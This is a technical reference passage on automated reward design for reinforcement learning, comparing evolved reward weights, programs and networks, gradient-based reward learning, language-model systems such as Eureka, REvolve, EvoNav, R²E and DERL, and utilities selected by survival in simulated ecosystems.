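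When the task reward is rare, any extra feedback may help, so a good test of evolved reward bonuses also includes random ones. Gulčíková (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some agents with evolved bonuses learned up to 15 times as fast as agents with no bonus. But randomly generated bonuses also helped somewhat, and evolved bonuses outperformed them mainly with PPO. Gulčíková's fitness function combined smooth learning, high final performance and stable behaviour, on the theory that these qualities are easier to define than a good reward.

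Programs are also easier to inspect than neural networks, at least in principle. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) limited their trees to three layers of operations. One evolved reward for a helicopter game used 22 operations, while the neural networks that produced the reward in a rival method had 5,634 parameters. But the program included the tangent of a cosine of the distance to the next obstacle, and Sheikh and colleagues don't claim it is interpretable.

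Their results also depended on more than the rewards. Half of the agents learned from evolved rewards, half had directly evolved policies, and all shared their experience. This mixture beat directly evolved policies alone on three of four simulated movement tasks. Agents with only evolved rewards did badly on those tasks, although they fully solved two simple games.

### Neural networks

A neural network can approximate a huge range of reward functions without a list of operations. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, keep one central network with weights ψ. In each generation they make n copies and add random noise, εᵢ, to all the weights of copy i. They train a new agent on each copy's rewards and give the copy a score, Fᵢ. Then they shift the central network towards the noise that scored well:

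ψ ← ψ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here σ is the size of the noise and α is the size of the step. A reward scores better when an agent trained with it needs fewer steps to solve the task, and it is penalised if the agent never reaches the task's passing mark. The method therefore still relies on a task reward that somebody wrote.

The designer can also restrict what the network expresses. In two of Ferreira and colleagues' four versions, the network supplies the potential Φ for a shaping bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the other two, the agent receives Φ(s′) directly. Within each pair, one version adds this term to the task reward and the other replaces the task reward with it. Adding a shaping bonus guarantees that the best policy stays the same, while using Φ(s′) directly allows more kinds of reward without that guarantee.

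In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) illustrate the danger of using state values directly as rewards. They calculated how valuable each square of a small grid was for reaching a goal. The agent did very well when they turned these values into a shaping bonus, but when it received the values themselves as rewards, it did worse than with random negative rewards. It spent most of its time at one square short of the goal, apparently because it could collect reward there in a loop.

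A flexible utility can also become too specialised for one learner. Ferreira and colleagues evolved whole artificial environments, including their rewards, and then trained agents with various settings in them. These agents learned poorly if every agent in the search had used the same settings, and much better if the search had varied them. A reward network could presumably have the same problem.

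### Reward signals without features

The most direct approach is to evolve the sequence of rewards itself. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) proposes an algorithm that can change the reward at any time step, with no prespecified features. With two possible values at each of a million steps, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The reward also has to depend on what happens, because a sequence that depended only on the time step would give every policy the same total over a life of fixed length.

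In their experiment, Muszyński and colleagues made the reward depend on the ball's position in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's own paddle. Each region gives a reward of 0 or 1 while the ball is in it, so there are only 2³ = 8 possible signals. The signal 100, for example, rewards the agent only while the ball is behind the opponent's paddle. The experiment therefore used features that people had chosen, although the agent saw only the pixels.

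The search started with three random signals and trained an agent on each. After every further million steps, it tested the agents for 100,000 steps, removed the worst signal for each of three goals and added two new signals. It continued until it had tried all eight signals and each goal had one survivor. The hand-coded baselines gave a reward for scoring a point, for losing a point, or for each step on which neither player scored. These are the averages over eight tests:

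| Goal | Measure | Surviving signal | Its score | Hand-coded baseline | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Points won | 100 | 337 | 361 | 64 |
| Losing | Points lost | 000 | 1,342 | 1,382 | 981 |
| Cooperating | Steps per point | 110 | 187 | 155 | 96 |

The evolved signal clearly beat the baseline only for cooperation. It rewarded the agent for scoring as well as for keeping the ball in play, which a person might not have thought of. But the more obvious signal 010, which rewards only keeping the ball in play, did equally well on average. For winning, the agent scored more points in the last test with the evolved signal than with the baseline, 505 against 482, and its results were steadier. But it won more points on average with the baseline.

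The utility function that survived selection for losing gives no reward. Its agent learned nothing and lost nearly every point anyway, so selection can favour a utility function that has no influence on behaviour.

People also wrote the three goal functions used for selection, which measured points won, points lost and time per point. In Pong, such a goal already works as a reward, as the baseline for winning shows.

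### Searching by gradient

The outer loop can use gradients if the learner's updates are differentiable. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, represent the reward by a neural network with a memory, which takes in the agent's whole history. The agent learns only from this network's rewards. Because its learning rule is a smooth formula, a computer can work out how a small change in the network's weights, η, would have changed the policy's parameters, θ. The gradient for improving the reward is

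∇J(η) = E[G × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) × ∇_η θ]

G is the discounted total of task rewards over the rest of the agent's life. The middle factor is how the policy's parameters affect the probability of the action a that the agent took in state s. The last factor is how the reward network affects those parameters. If an action led to a high G, the update changes the reward network so that future agents learn to take that action more often.

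In this formula G is a number that multiplies the rest, so the method doesn't have to differentiate the task score. It does need access to the learner's internals, a differentiable learning rule, and enough memory to trace many updates. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues trace only a limited number and train a second network to predict the remaining task reward. Evolution needs only a score at the end of a lifetime. Ferreira and colleagues chose it partly because it works with any learner and because such gradients can be unstable and take a lot of computation.

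The gradient method needs fewer trials than an evolutionary search, which gets only one number from each lifetime. A gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight at once. Dabney and Barto used gradients in the Hungry-Thirsty domain and needed a little over 100 updates, each based on a single lifetime. Their search took minutes, and they call it much faster than exhaustive search or genetic algorithms. The reward it found did nearly as well as the best brute-force table, but slightly worse than a simple handwritten reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 at every other step. Their version needed a known, differentiable formula for fitness. It also got no gradient from a lifetime in which the agent never ate, so after each such lifetime they made a partly random change to the reward.

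The savings let Zheng and colleagues search for much more complex rewards. In one of their worlds, an agent could collect objects A, B and C over many short episodes. In each new lifetime, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged the agent to try A and C in the early episodes, discouraged it from touching B, and then steered it to whichever of A and C had turned out better. Fixed weights on the three objects couldn't do this, because the right choice depends on what happened earlier in the agent's life.

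Zheng and colleagues trained the reward with one type of learner, but the finished reward also helped a Q-learning agent, agents whose left and right were swapped, and agents that could move diagonally. So although the gradient method needs a differentiable learner during the search, the reward it finds can still be useful to other kinds of learner.

### How quickly the space grows

Suppose a utility has n components and the search allows L levels for each weight. The number of candidates is

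L × L × … × L = Lⁿ

Each additional component multiplies the number by L. The last column assumes that a training run takes one minute and that the computer does one run at a time:

| Components | 5 levels | 10 levels | Time to test all with 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | under 2 hours |
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 7 | 78,125 | 10 million | 19 years |
| 12 | 244 million | 1 trillion | 1.9 million years |

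Seven is a modest number of components. Bailey's simulated creatures have seven, and the boxes experiment also had seven numbers to set, with its 54,000 candidates amounting to fewer than five levels for each on average. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that they used only a few features to keep the search tractable. If the reward could also have depended on which of the 36 squares the agent was in, there would have been up to 252 numbers to set, and five levels for each would have given about 10¹⁷⁶ candidates.

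There are even more possible programs and networks. A full tree with three layers of two-input operations has seven operations and eight leaves, each holding a variable. With ten operations and four variables to choose from, there are 10⁷ × 4⁸, or about 655 billion, possible trees. With eight variables, there are 256 times as many. A small network with eight inputs and one layer of 32 units has 321 weights, so ten possible values for each weight would give 10³²¹ networks.

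Nobody tests all of these, and a larger space isn't always proportionally harder to search. Many programs compute the same reward, and Niekum's distractors slowed evolution far less than the number of possible programs would suggest. A search that learns from earlier trials can skip most of the space, but it needs enough trials to learn from. Faust and colleagues' 1,000 trials for four weights would cover a grid with between five and six levels per weight. Metoyer's 120 candidates for twelve numbers are far fewer than the 4,096 needed for a grid with two levels per number.

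With few trials and a large space, a search can easily settle on a reward that worked once by luck. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* let the weights on agency, novelty and reactivity change during training, so each search had to set fifteen numbers instead of three. Each search tried up to 12 candidates in each of 15 generations and scored every candidate on one training run, using the same random seed. On one puzzle, all four search methods matched or beat the task reward over ten seeds, with the best averaging 0.744 against 0.668. On the other, the best method averaged 0.902 against 0.871, but two methods averaged only 0.266 because their agents failed completely on seven of the ten seeds. The searches on that puzzle had stopped improving after the first generation, which was random.

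A richer space of utility functions requires fewer assumptions about what matters, but searching it takes more candidates, and more lifetimes per candidate to distinguish skill from luck. Weights take the least computation and suit cases where the designer can list the relevant components but is unsure how to balance them. Programs make sense when the variables are known but the way to combine them isn't. A network with a memory is worth the extra computation when the right reward depends on the agent's past, and gradients can make the search practical if the learner allows them.

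## Using language models to write and revise reward functions

Random mutation wastes many candidates because most random changes to a program make it worse. In the procedure researchers now use most, a large language model makes the changes instead. The model has learned from huge amounts of text and code, so it can write a Python reward function from a description of the task. The rest of the outer loop stays the same. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eureka* that rewards produced this way can match or beat those written by experts. They cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent considered their rewards suboptimal.

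### The loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 published methods into one framework. Most of them follow these steps:

1. The researcher gives the language model a description of the task and the code or list of variables that defines what the agent can observe and do. If the environment came with a reward function, the researcher removes it.
2. The model writes several candidate reward programs, often 8 or 16.
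3. The system discards programs that don't run. Some methods also screen for quality. One called CARD checks whether a reward ranks stored successful attempts above failed ones.
4. A new agent learns from each remaining reward.
5. The system scores each agent by the selection criterion and writes a short report on how its training went.
6. The model reads the best programs and their reports, then mutates or recombines them to produce the next batch.
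7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out.

In the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket, for example, the model might start with "food − 0.1 × damage". An agent with this reward settles in the thicket and dies on day 24, having eaten 104 units. The report would show that each day in the thicket earned 5 points for food and lost only 1 for damage, so the model might raise the damage weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The next agent would then go to the meadow and eat 202 units. A random mutation would be as likely to lower the weight as to raise it.

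### What a language model adds, and its bias

A random change to Python code usually breaks it. Genetic programming avoids this by editing trees built from a fixed set of operations, whereas a language model can use the whole programming language and still write mostly valid code. Occasional errors matter little when the model writes many programs at once. If each program runs with probability p, the probability that all K of them fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. Even if only a quarter of programs ran, all 16 programs in a batch would fail about 1 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues found at least one working program among 16 first attempts in every environment they tried.

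The language model also adds domain knowledge. Hazra and colleagues describe ordinary evolutionary algorithms as blind searches, and they use a language model for its common sense about how people behave. It can supply, for instance, the guess that a robot hand should get close to an object before turning it. The designer no longer has to write such knowledge down, but it's still prior knowledge, and nobody has chosen or checked most of it.

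This knowledge biases the search towards the kinds of reward that people usually write. Most generated rewards are weighted sums of components, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Prompts can strengthen the bias. For example, Hazra and colleagues ask the model for a sum of components and suggest rescaling them with an exponential function.

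A model may also have seen a benchmark's original reward during training. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely for their tasks, which were released around or after GPT-4's training data cutoff. Hazra and colleagues renamed the variables and didn't tell the model which simulator they were using.

### Eureka

Eureka uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains an agent on each in a fast simulator. GPT-4 then revises the best one. For each task, Ma and colleagues did five independent runs of five rounds each, so they could test up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 reward functions.

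Eureka requires every reward program to list its components separately, so that it can record each component's value at several points during training and report the values to GPT-4 along with the fitness score. GPT-4 can then change a constant, change the form of a component or add a new one. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4's first draft included the distance between the fingertips and the object as a positive term, which would reward the hand for staying away. A revision replaced the distance d with e^(−10d), which is largest when the fingers touch the object. Other revisions made the reward for the correct angle more sharply peaked and penalised spinning the object too fast.

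The 29 test tasks involved 10 simulated robots. Nine tasks used robots such as a four-legged walker, a quadcopter and a robot arm, and the other 20 required two hands to work together, for example to pass an object between them or turn a cup around. The baselines were rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat the human-written rewards on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent apparently includes ties, because their detailed results describe Eureka as equal or better on all nine single-robot tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total.

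The learner's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, which favoured them in the comparison. But Eureka could test hundreds of rewards on the same measure that decided the final comparison, and the human rewards got no such search. GPT-4's first attempts were worse than the human rewards on average, so Eureka's advantage came from the whole loop of testing and revision.

Two other tests by Ma and colleagues support this. Two rounds of 16 rewards each worked better than 32 first attempts. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores, without the reward components' values, the average normalised score on the single-robot tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

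Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4 human-written reward functions as a starting point on several of the two-handed tasks. This worked better than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even where the human reward was poor. The researchers suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. If so, a language model is most useful for combining the variables, which is the part of reward design that people find hardest.

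In Ma and colleagues' best-known demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen. An agent trained directly on spinning couldn't complete one turn, so they first trained an agent to move the pen to random orientations and then to follow the sequence of orientations in a spin. Eureka wrote the reward, but people came up with the two training stages.

Ma and colleagues contrast Eureka with earlier evolutionary searches, which they describe as tuning parameters within fixed templates. That description fits Faust and colleagues' search, but Niekum and colleagues had already evolved whole programs. Eureka added a much larger space of programs and a way to make informed changes to them.

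### REvolve: human votes as fitness

Eureka normally needs a formula for fitness, but Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic report with written human comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. In a test with 20 people, a large majority preferred the resulting gait, which was slightly slower but more stable.

REvolve uses human judgement to select reward functions as well as revise them. Hazra and colleagues also object to Eureka's greedy search, which builds each round on one reward function and discards the rest. They argue that the search wastes useful candidates and can settle too early on one kind of solution.

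REvolve instead divides its rewards among 13 subpopulations, called islands. To make a new reward, it picks an island and then one or two parents, favouring those with higher fitness. Half the time, GPT-4 mutates one component of a single parent; otherwise, it combines the best components of two. The new reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average. Rewards occasionally migrate between islands, which spreads good ideas without making every island the same.

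Under the Elo system, which turns the votes into fitness scores, every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

After a comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E_A is A's expected result. If the two have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. If A is rated 1600 and B 1400, E_A is 0.76, so A gains about 8 points for a win, while B would gain about 24. Evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward.

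Ten evaluators per generation each compared 20 pairs of videos, making 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. New evaluators then compared the best policies from each method:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
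| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

By the Elo formula, these ratings imply that REvolve's driving would beat Eureka's in about 61 per cent of comparisons when both use human feedback, and would beat driving trained with the expert-designed reward in about 74 per cent. For humanoid running, REvolve would beat Eureka in only 54 per cent. Human feedback helped both methods on all three tasks. In a separate driving test, mutation and crossover together did better than crossover alone, and mutation alone did worst. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

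Hazra and colleagues also used REvolve's best driving reward to train new agents on new simulated roads. In heavier traffic, these agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, compared with 99 for Eureka's reward and 71 for the expert's. REvolve's reward transferred better than the other two, but the agents still drove badly. The researchers suggest that the agents' vision sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a different reward wouldn't fix.

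One generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Seven generations would therefore take about two weeks, or 5,600 processor-hours. Nearly all of that time goes into training agents.

### EvoNav: testing cheaply before training fully

A search can try more candidate rewards if it rejects bad ones before full training. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that has to cross a simulated space with up to 20 people moving around. It keeps eight rewards and tests them in three stages.

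The first stage trains no agents. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 scenarios with 10 recorded robot paths in each. A simple rule ranks the paths, putting success above progress and progress above collision, and each candidate reward ranks the same paths by how much reward they would earn. The score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For n paths without ties, the correlation is

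ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If the rule ranks four paths 1, 2, 3, 4 and a reward ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so the language model can mutate and recombine rewards for ten generations with very little computation.

In each of the second stage's 16 rounds, a small agent learns from each reward for just 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward according to the results. Only the third stage uses full training, with 10 million steps per agent and three rounds of revision. EvoNav therefore needs 24 full training runs (8 candidates × 3 rounds), while fully training every candidate in all 29 rounds would take 232.

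Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting rewards using the same type of agent and the same training procedure. These are the results when people in the crowd could change their destinations, in per cent:

| Reward | Reached goal | Collided | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ (hand-designed) | 89.4 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
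| EvoNav | 93.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 |

EvoNav's search used 9.2 processor-hours, compared with 36 for CARD. EvoNav used ten times as much text from the language model, but the text was so cheap that EvoNav still cost less in total, at $4.81 compared with $18.02.

EvoNav's robot collided less than the one with the hand-designed reward but spent nearly twice as much time where people were about to walk. The language model received this measure during the last two stages, but the final reward still did worse on it than the hand-designed one. For a robot working among the public, fewer collisions may not make up for getting in people's way more.

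Most of the improvement in reaching the goal came before full training. The success rate was 90.1 per cent after the first stage, 92.9 after the second and 93.2 after the third, although the third stage cut collisions from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent. The method depends on low-compute tests ranking rewards roughly as full training would. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that scores in the second and third stages have nearly identical distributions. That is fairly weak evidence, because two tests can produce the same distribution of scores even if different rewards score best in each.

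### R²E: dividing the search into roles

EvoNav reduces the computation needed for each candidate, while Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of a fixed number of candidates in *R²E*. They argue that drawing all candidates from one prompt makes them too similar. They also point out that Eureka always revises the best reward from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one.

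R²E keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer looks for new kinds of reward, the Guardian makes small changes to stabilise the best reward, and the Evolver combines two good rewards and mutates the result. The first round has no roles. Over the next four rounds, the Explorer's share of the 16 candidates falls from 12 to none, while the Guardian's and the Evolver's shares each rise from 2 to 8.

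On a robot-hand task, the Explorer's rewards scored an average of 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's and 17.7 for the Evolver's. The Explorer is still useful because one unusual success can give the other roles something to improve. When Chang and colleagues kept the three roles at nearly equal numbers throughout, results were worse on all four tasks they tried.

Chang and colleagues tested R²E on 14 robot tasks and gave every automatic method the same language model and the same number of candidates. For six of the tasks, they report normalised scores, on which 0 is the result of learning from the task score alone and 1 is the result of the human-written reward. One task, opening a cabinet, has a large effect on the average. Recalculating from the individual results gives:

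| Method | All six tasks | Cabinet | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 3.10 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1.97 | 5.87 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 6.63 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 8.13 | 1.36 |

RF-Agent explores a tree of possible revisions. Chang and colleagues give REvolve's average as 1.85, but its task results imply 1.97. On the cabinet task, the human-written reward scored only 0.12 and R²E scored a perfect 1, which inflates the ratio between them. R²E still comes first without that task, but by much less.

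Storing 16 rewards in memory instead of 5 lowered the score on a walking task from 7.3 to 3.8, well below the human-written reward's 6.3. Chang and colleagues explain that a larger pool makes the search pick weaker parents more often. Using 24 candidates per round instead of 16 raised the walking score to 8.0.

Methods with more complicated searches don't always do better when other researchers test them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with matched training budgets. REvolve was the strongest overall, falling behind only on one group of humanoid tasks, but none of the others consistently stood out. Of 30 design choices that the study tested separately, only four clearly helped:

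- keeping the version of an agent that scored highest on its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as fitness
- letting the model see four turns of its earlier work

After trying 24 configurations on four tasks, the study then added five simple features to an existing method. The two resulting versions ranked first and second across 21 tasks, and kept those ranks when the development tasks were excluded. A new search should therefore probably start with a simple loop and add islands or roles only if they improve results on the task at hand.

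### DERL: training the model that proposes rewards

In all these systems, the language model's weights stay fixed. Information about earlier candidates is available to the model only in its prompt and is not kept after the search ends. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model instead. Its system, DERL, uses a small language model with half a billion parameters to propose reward functions. In each round, the model writes eight reward functions, an agent trains on each, and the agent's success on separate validation tasks serves as the language model's reward.

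If the proposer has parameters ψ and writes reward φ with probability π_ψ(φ), and v(φ) is the validation score, the gradient is

∇J(ψ) = E[v(φ) × ∇_ψ log π_ψ(φ)]

DERL compares each score with the average of its group, then makes rewards that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. It treats the agent's training as a black box, whereas Zheng and colleagues' gradient method needs access to the learner's internals.

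DERL stores what it has learned in the proposer's parameters, rather than in surviving rewards as a population search does. These parameters affect everything the proposer writes next, so no reward has to survive from one round to the next. Cheng and colleagues also call this evolution, but DERL's outer loop is reinforcement learning, and its candidates don't inherit from one another.

DERL's agents are also language models, and they do household chores in a text world called ALFWorld and school science tasks in one called ScienceWorld. The proposer can't write arbitrary code. It combines four components with numbers and arithmetic: whether the agent succeeded, and how well its actions matched their stated purpose in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One of its rewards was

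g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3

A successful attempt with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts would earn 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

The success rates below are in per cent. "Familiar" tasks resemble those used in training, while "new" tasks belong to types that the agent never trained on:

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
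| Average of the four components | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR (hand-designed) | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one reward throughout | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a new reward for each phase | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

DERL clearly outperforms RLVMR on new tasks when using a single reward, but its lead on familiar tasks is too small to be certain. Changing the reward during training more than doubled success on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but hardly helped on new ones.

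In mathematics, the outcome is already a good reward, because a program can check the answer. An equal mix of reward components, including some for the answer's format, raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but lowered them on the harder MATH benchmark. After training on both, agents with one DERL reward scored 87.0 per cent on GSM8K and 60.2 per cent on MATH, compared with 82.6 and 58.8 per cent for agents rewarded only for correct answers.

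Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training the proposer was worthwhile, using a smaller agent on GSM8K and equal numbers of trials. The agent reached 79.2 per cent accuracy with DERL's final reward, 77.2 per cent with rewards that GPT-4o, a much larger language model, revised using earlier scores, and 76.5 per cent with random proposals from the untrained small model. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8 per cent.

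The proposer may mainly learn to avoid bad rewards. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. Some early programs didn't run, and others penalised success. A larger language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so training would have fewer to correct. DERL's search for a single reward takes 40 to 128 training runs, so it makes most sense when many agents will use that reward.

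### Where the goal comes from

All five systems need people to describe the task and decide how to judge success:

| System | What people told the language model | What selected the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A task description and the environment's variables | The benchmark's measure of success |
| REvolve (driving) | Drive smoothly without crashing, near the centre of the road, at 9.0–10.5 metres per second | Votes on videos |
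| EvoNav | Reward progress and penalise closeness to people; a sample reward gave 10 for arriving and −20 for a collision | A rule for ranking paths, then measures of navigation |
| R²E | A task description and the environment's code | The benchmark's measure of success |
| DERL | Four ready-made components, including task success | Success on validation tasks |

REvolve's prompt for the driving task is especially detailed. Hazra and colleagues use human votes because good driving is hard to put into words, yet the prompt specifies a speed range, which their hand-written fitness function and the expert's reward also use. The votes did improve on automatic feedback, but the prompt already described much of the goal before the search began.

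A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, can replace the human voters or the benchmark score. One of the two simple methods from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* selects rewards this way, and it ranked above every published method in the comparison. But the model still needs a description of the task to assess whether the agent has completed it. Even Habitats, which uses no task score, relies on its designers' definition of diversity.

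Language models do most of the work of writing and tuning a reward function, but people still have to choose the goal. They help most when a designer can describe the task and recognise success but can't work out which feedback would teach an agent to achieve it. If the description leaves out something important, such as keeping out of people's way, the language model may add it from its general knowledge, but the search will keep it only if the selection criterion favours it.

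## Letting survival and reproduction select the utilities

All the searches in the previous section needed someone to define success. In a simulated ecosystem, nobody has to, because a utility spreads if the agents that hold it survive and reproduce.

Selrecting utilities by survival and reproduction can give different results from selecting them by a score. Suppose that agents in the world with the burrow, meadow and thicket have one offspring for every 40 units of food they eat. An agent that settles in the meadow has five offspring, the first on day 19. An agent that settles in the thicket has only two before it dies on day 24, but it has them on days 12 and 20, and they soon have offspring of their own. After 100 days, a founder in the thicket has 88 living descendants and a founder in the meadow has 31, if there is food for all of them. Selection therefore favours a low harm weight here,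 although it favoured a moderate one for the same food and damage when the criterion was total food eaten in a lifetime.

### An inherited sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put this kind of selection into a simulated world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Each agent has two small neural networks. The inherited evaluation network, which stays the same for life, takes in what the agent senses and puts out one number for how good the situation is. The action network chooses where to move. The agent inherits its starting weights but adjusts them after every step, using the signal

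reinforcement = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action in similar situations if the evaluation rises afterwards, and less likely if it falls. An agent born with a high evaluation of nearby plants therefore learns to walk towards plants, although no designer rewarded it for eating.

In this world, populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. But Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with every setting specified and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps:

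| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The new trials confirm the order, but adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by only 6 per cent. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, so 2,000 steps probably allowed too few generations for selection to work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo got a larger improvement by replacing both networks with short lists of soft if–then rules. Populations then lasted an average of 1,149 steps with learning alone and 1,277 with learning and evolution.

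In much longer runs, of more than three million steps, inherited goals can weaken. At first, agents learn to approach plants because their evaluation networks reward it. Agents born with some tendency to approach plants save learning time and leave more offspring, so over many generations the learned habit becomes an instinct. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Once agents approach plants from birth, mutations that make the evaluation network rate plants badly can accumulate. They do little harm because agents can feed by instinct before learning undoes it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe this as a shielding effect, in which a good action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. Their trials were far too short to test it.

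Selection therefore preserves a utility only while the agents' behaviour depends on it. In a population with good instincts, the inherited utility may be a poor guide to what keeps the agents alive, and a new learner trained on it might do badly. The two-loop procedure at the start of this reference avoids the problem by giving every new agent an untrained policy.

### RULE: weights that change with a parent's experience

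In Ackley and Littman's world, random mutation changes the evaluation network. Bailey's method, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), instead changes the reward according to what happened to the parent. The creatures, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time, eat plants and reproduce by touching. At each time step an Ent receives the reward

R = θ_food f + θ_birth b + θ_pain p + θ₁ΔC₁ + θ₂ΔC₂ + θ₃ΔC₃ + θ₄ΔC₄

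Each θ is a weight, and each ΔC is a change in how much the Ent has of something that Ents can give to one another:

| Term | What it measures | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| f | Food eaten | 0.3 |
| b | Offspring born, counted for both parents | 1 |
| p | Pain from collisions, bites or early death | −1 |
| ΔC₁ | Processed food | 0.1 |
| ΔC₂ | A service, such as grooming | 0.1 |
| ΔC₃ | A skill, such as playing music | 0.1 |
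| ΔC₄ | Coins picked up from the ground | 0.3 |

An Ent inherits these weights from its mother, along with a set of expectations. The expectation E[i,k] is how much reward an Ent should have collected from component i by the time it reaches age band k, where each band covers 20 seconds. The pain weight never changes. For the other six components, the algorithm is:

```
1  at birth, set A[i] = 0
2  at every time step while alive:
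3      A[i] = A[i] + reward just received from component i
4      if the Ent is giving birth:
5          k = the Ent's age band
6          if A[i] > E[i,k]:  add β[i] to θ[i] and α[i] to E[i,k]
7          if A[i] < E[i,k]:  subtract β[i] from θ[i] and α[i] from E[i,k]
8          copy all θ and E to the offspring
```

Lines 1 to 3 keep a running total of the reward from each component. Lines 4 and 5 look up the mother's age when it gives birth, because an older Ent has had more time to collect reward. Line 6 raises the weight of any component that brought more reward than expected, and line 7 lowers the weight of any that brought less. Both lines also move the expectation in the same direction as the weight. If the total matches the expectation, nothing changes. The steps α and β have fixed sizes, so a small shortfall has the same effect as a large one. Line 8 passes on the result.

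For coins, Bailey set β to 0.0114 and α to 0.00113. Suppose, with invented totals, that a mother gives birth at 90 seconds. By that age it expected a coin reward of 0.0040 but has collected only 0.0032. Its offspring inherits

θ₄ = 0.3000 − 0.0114 = 0.2886

E = 0.00400 − 0.00113 = 0.00287

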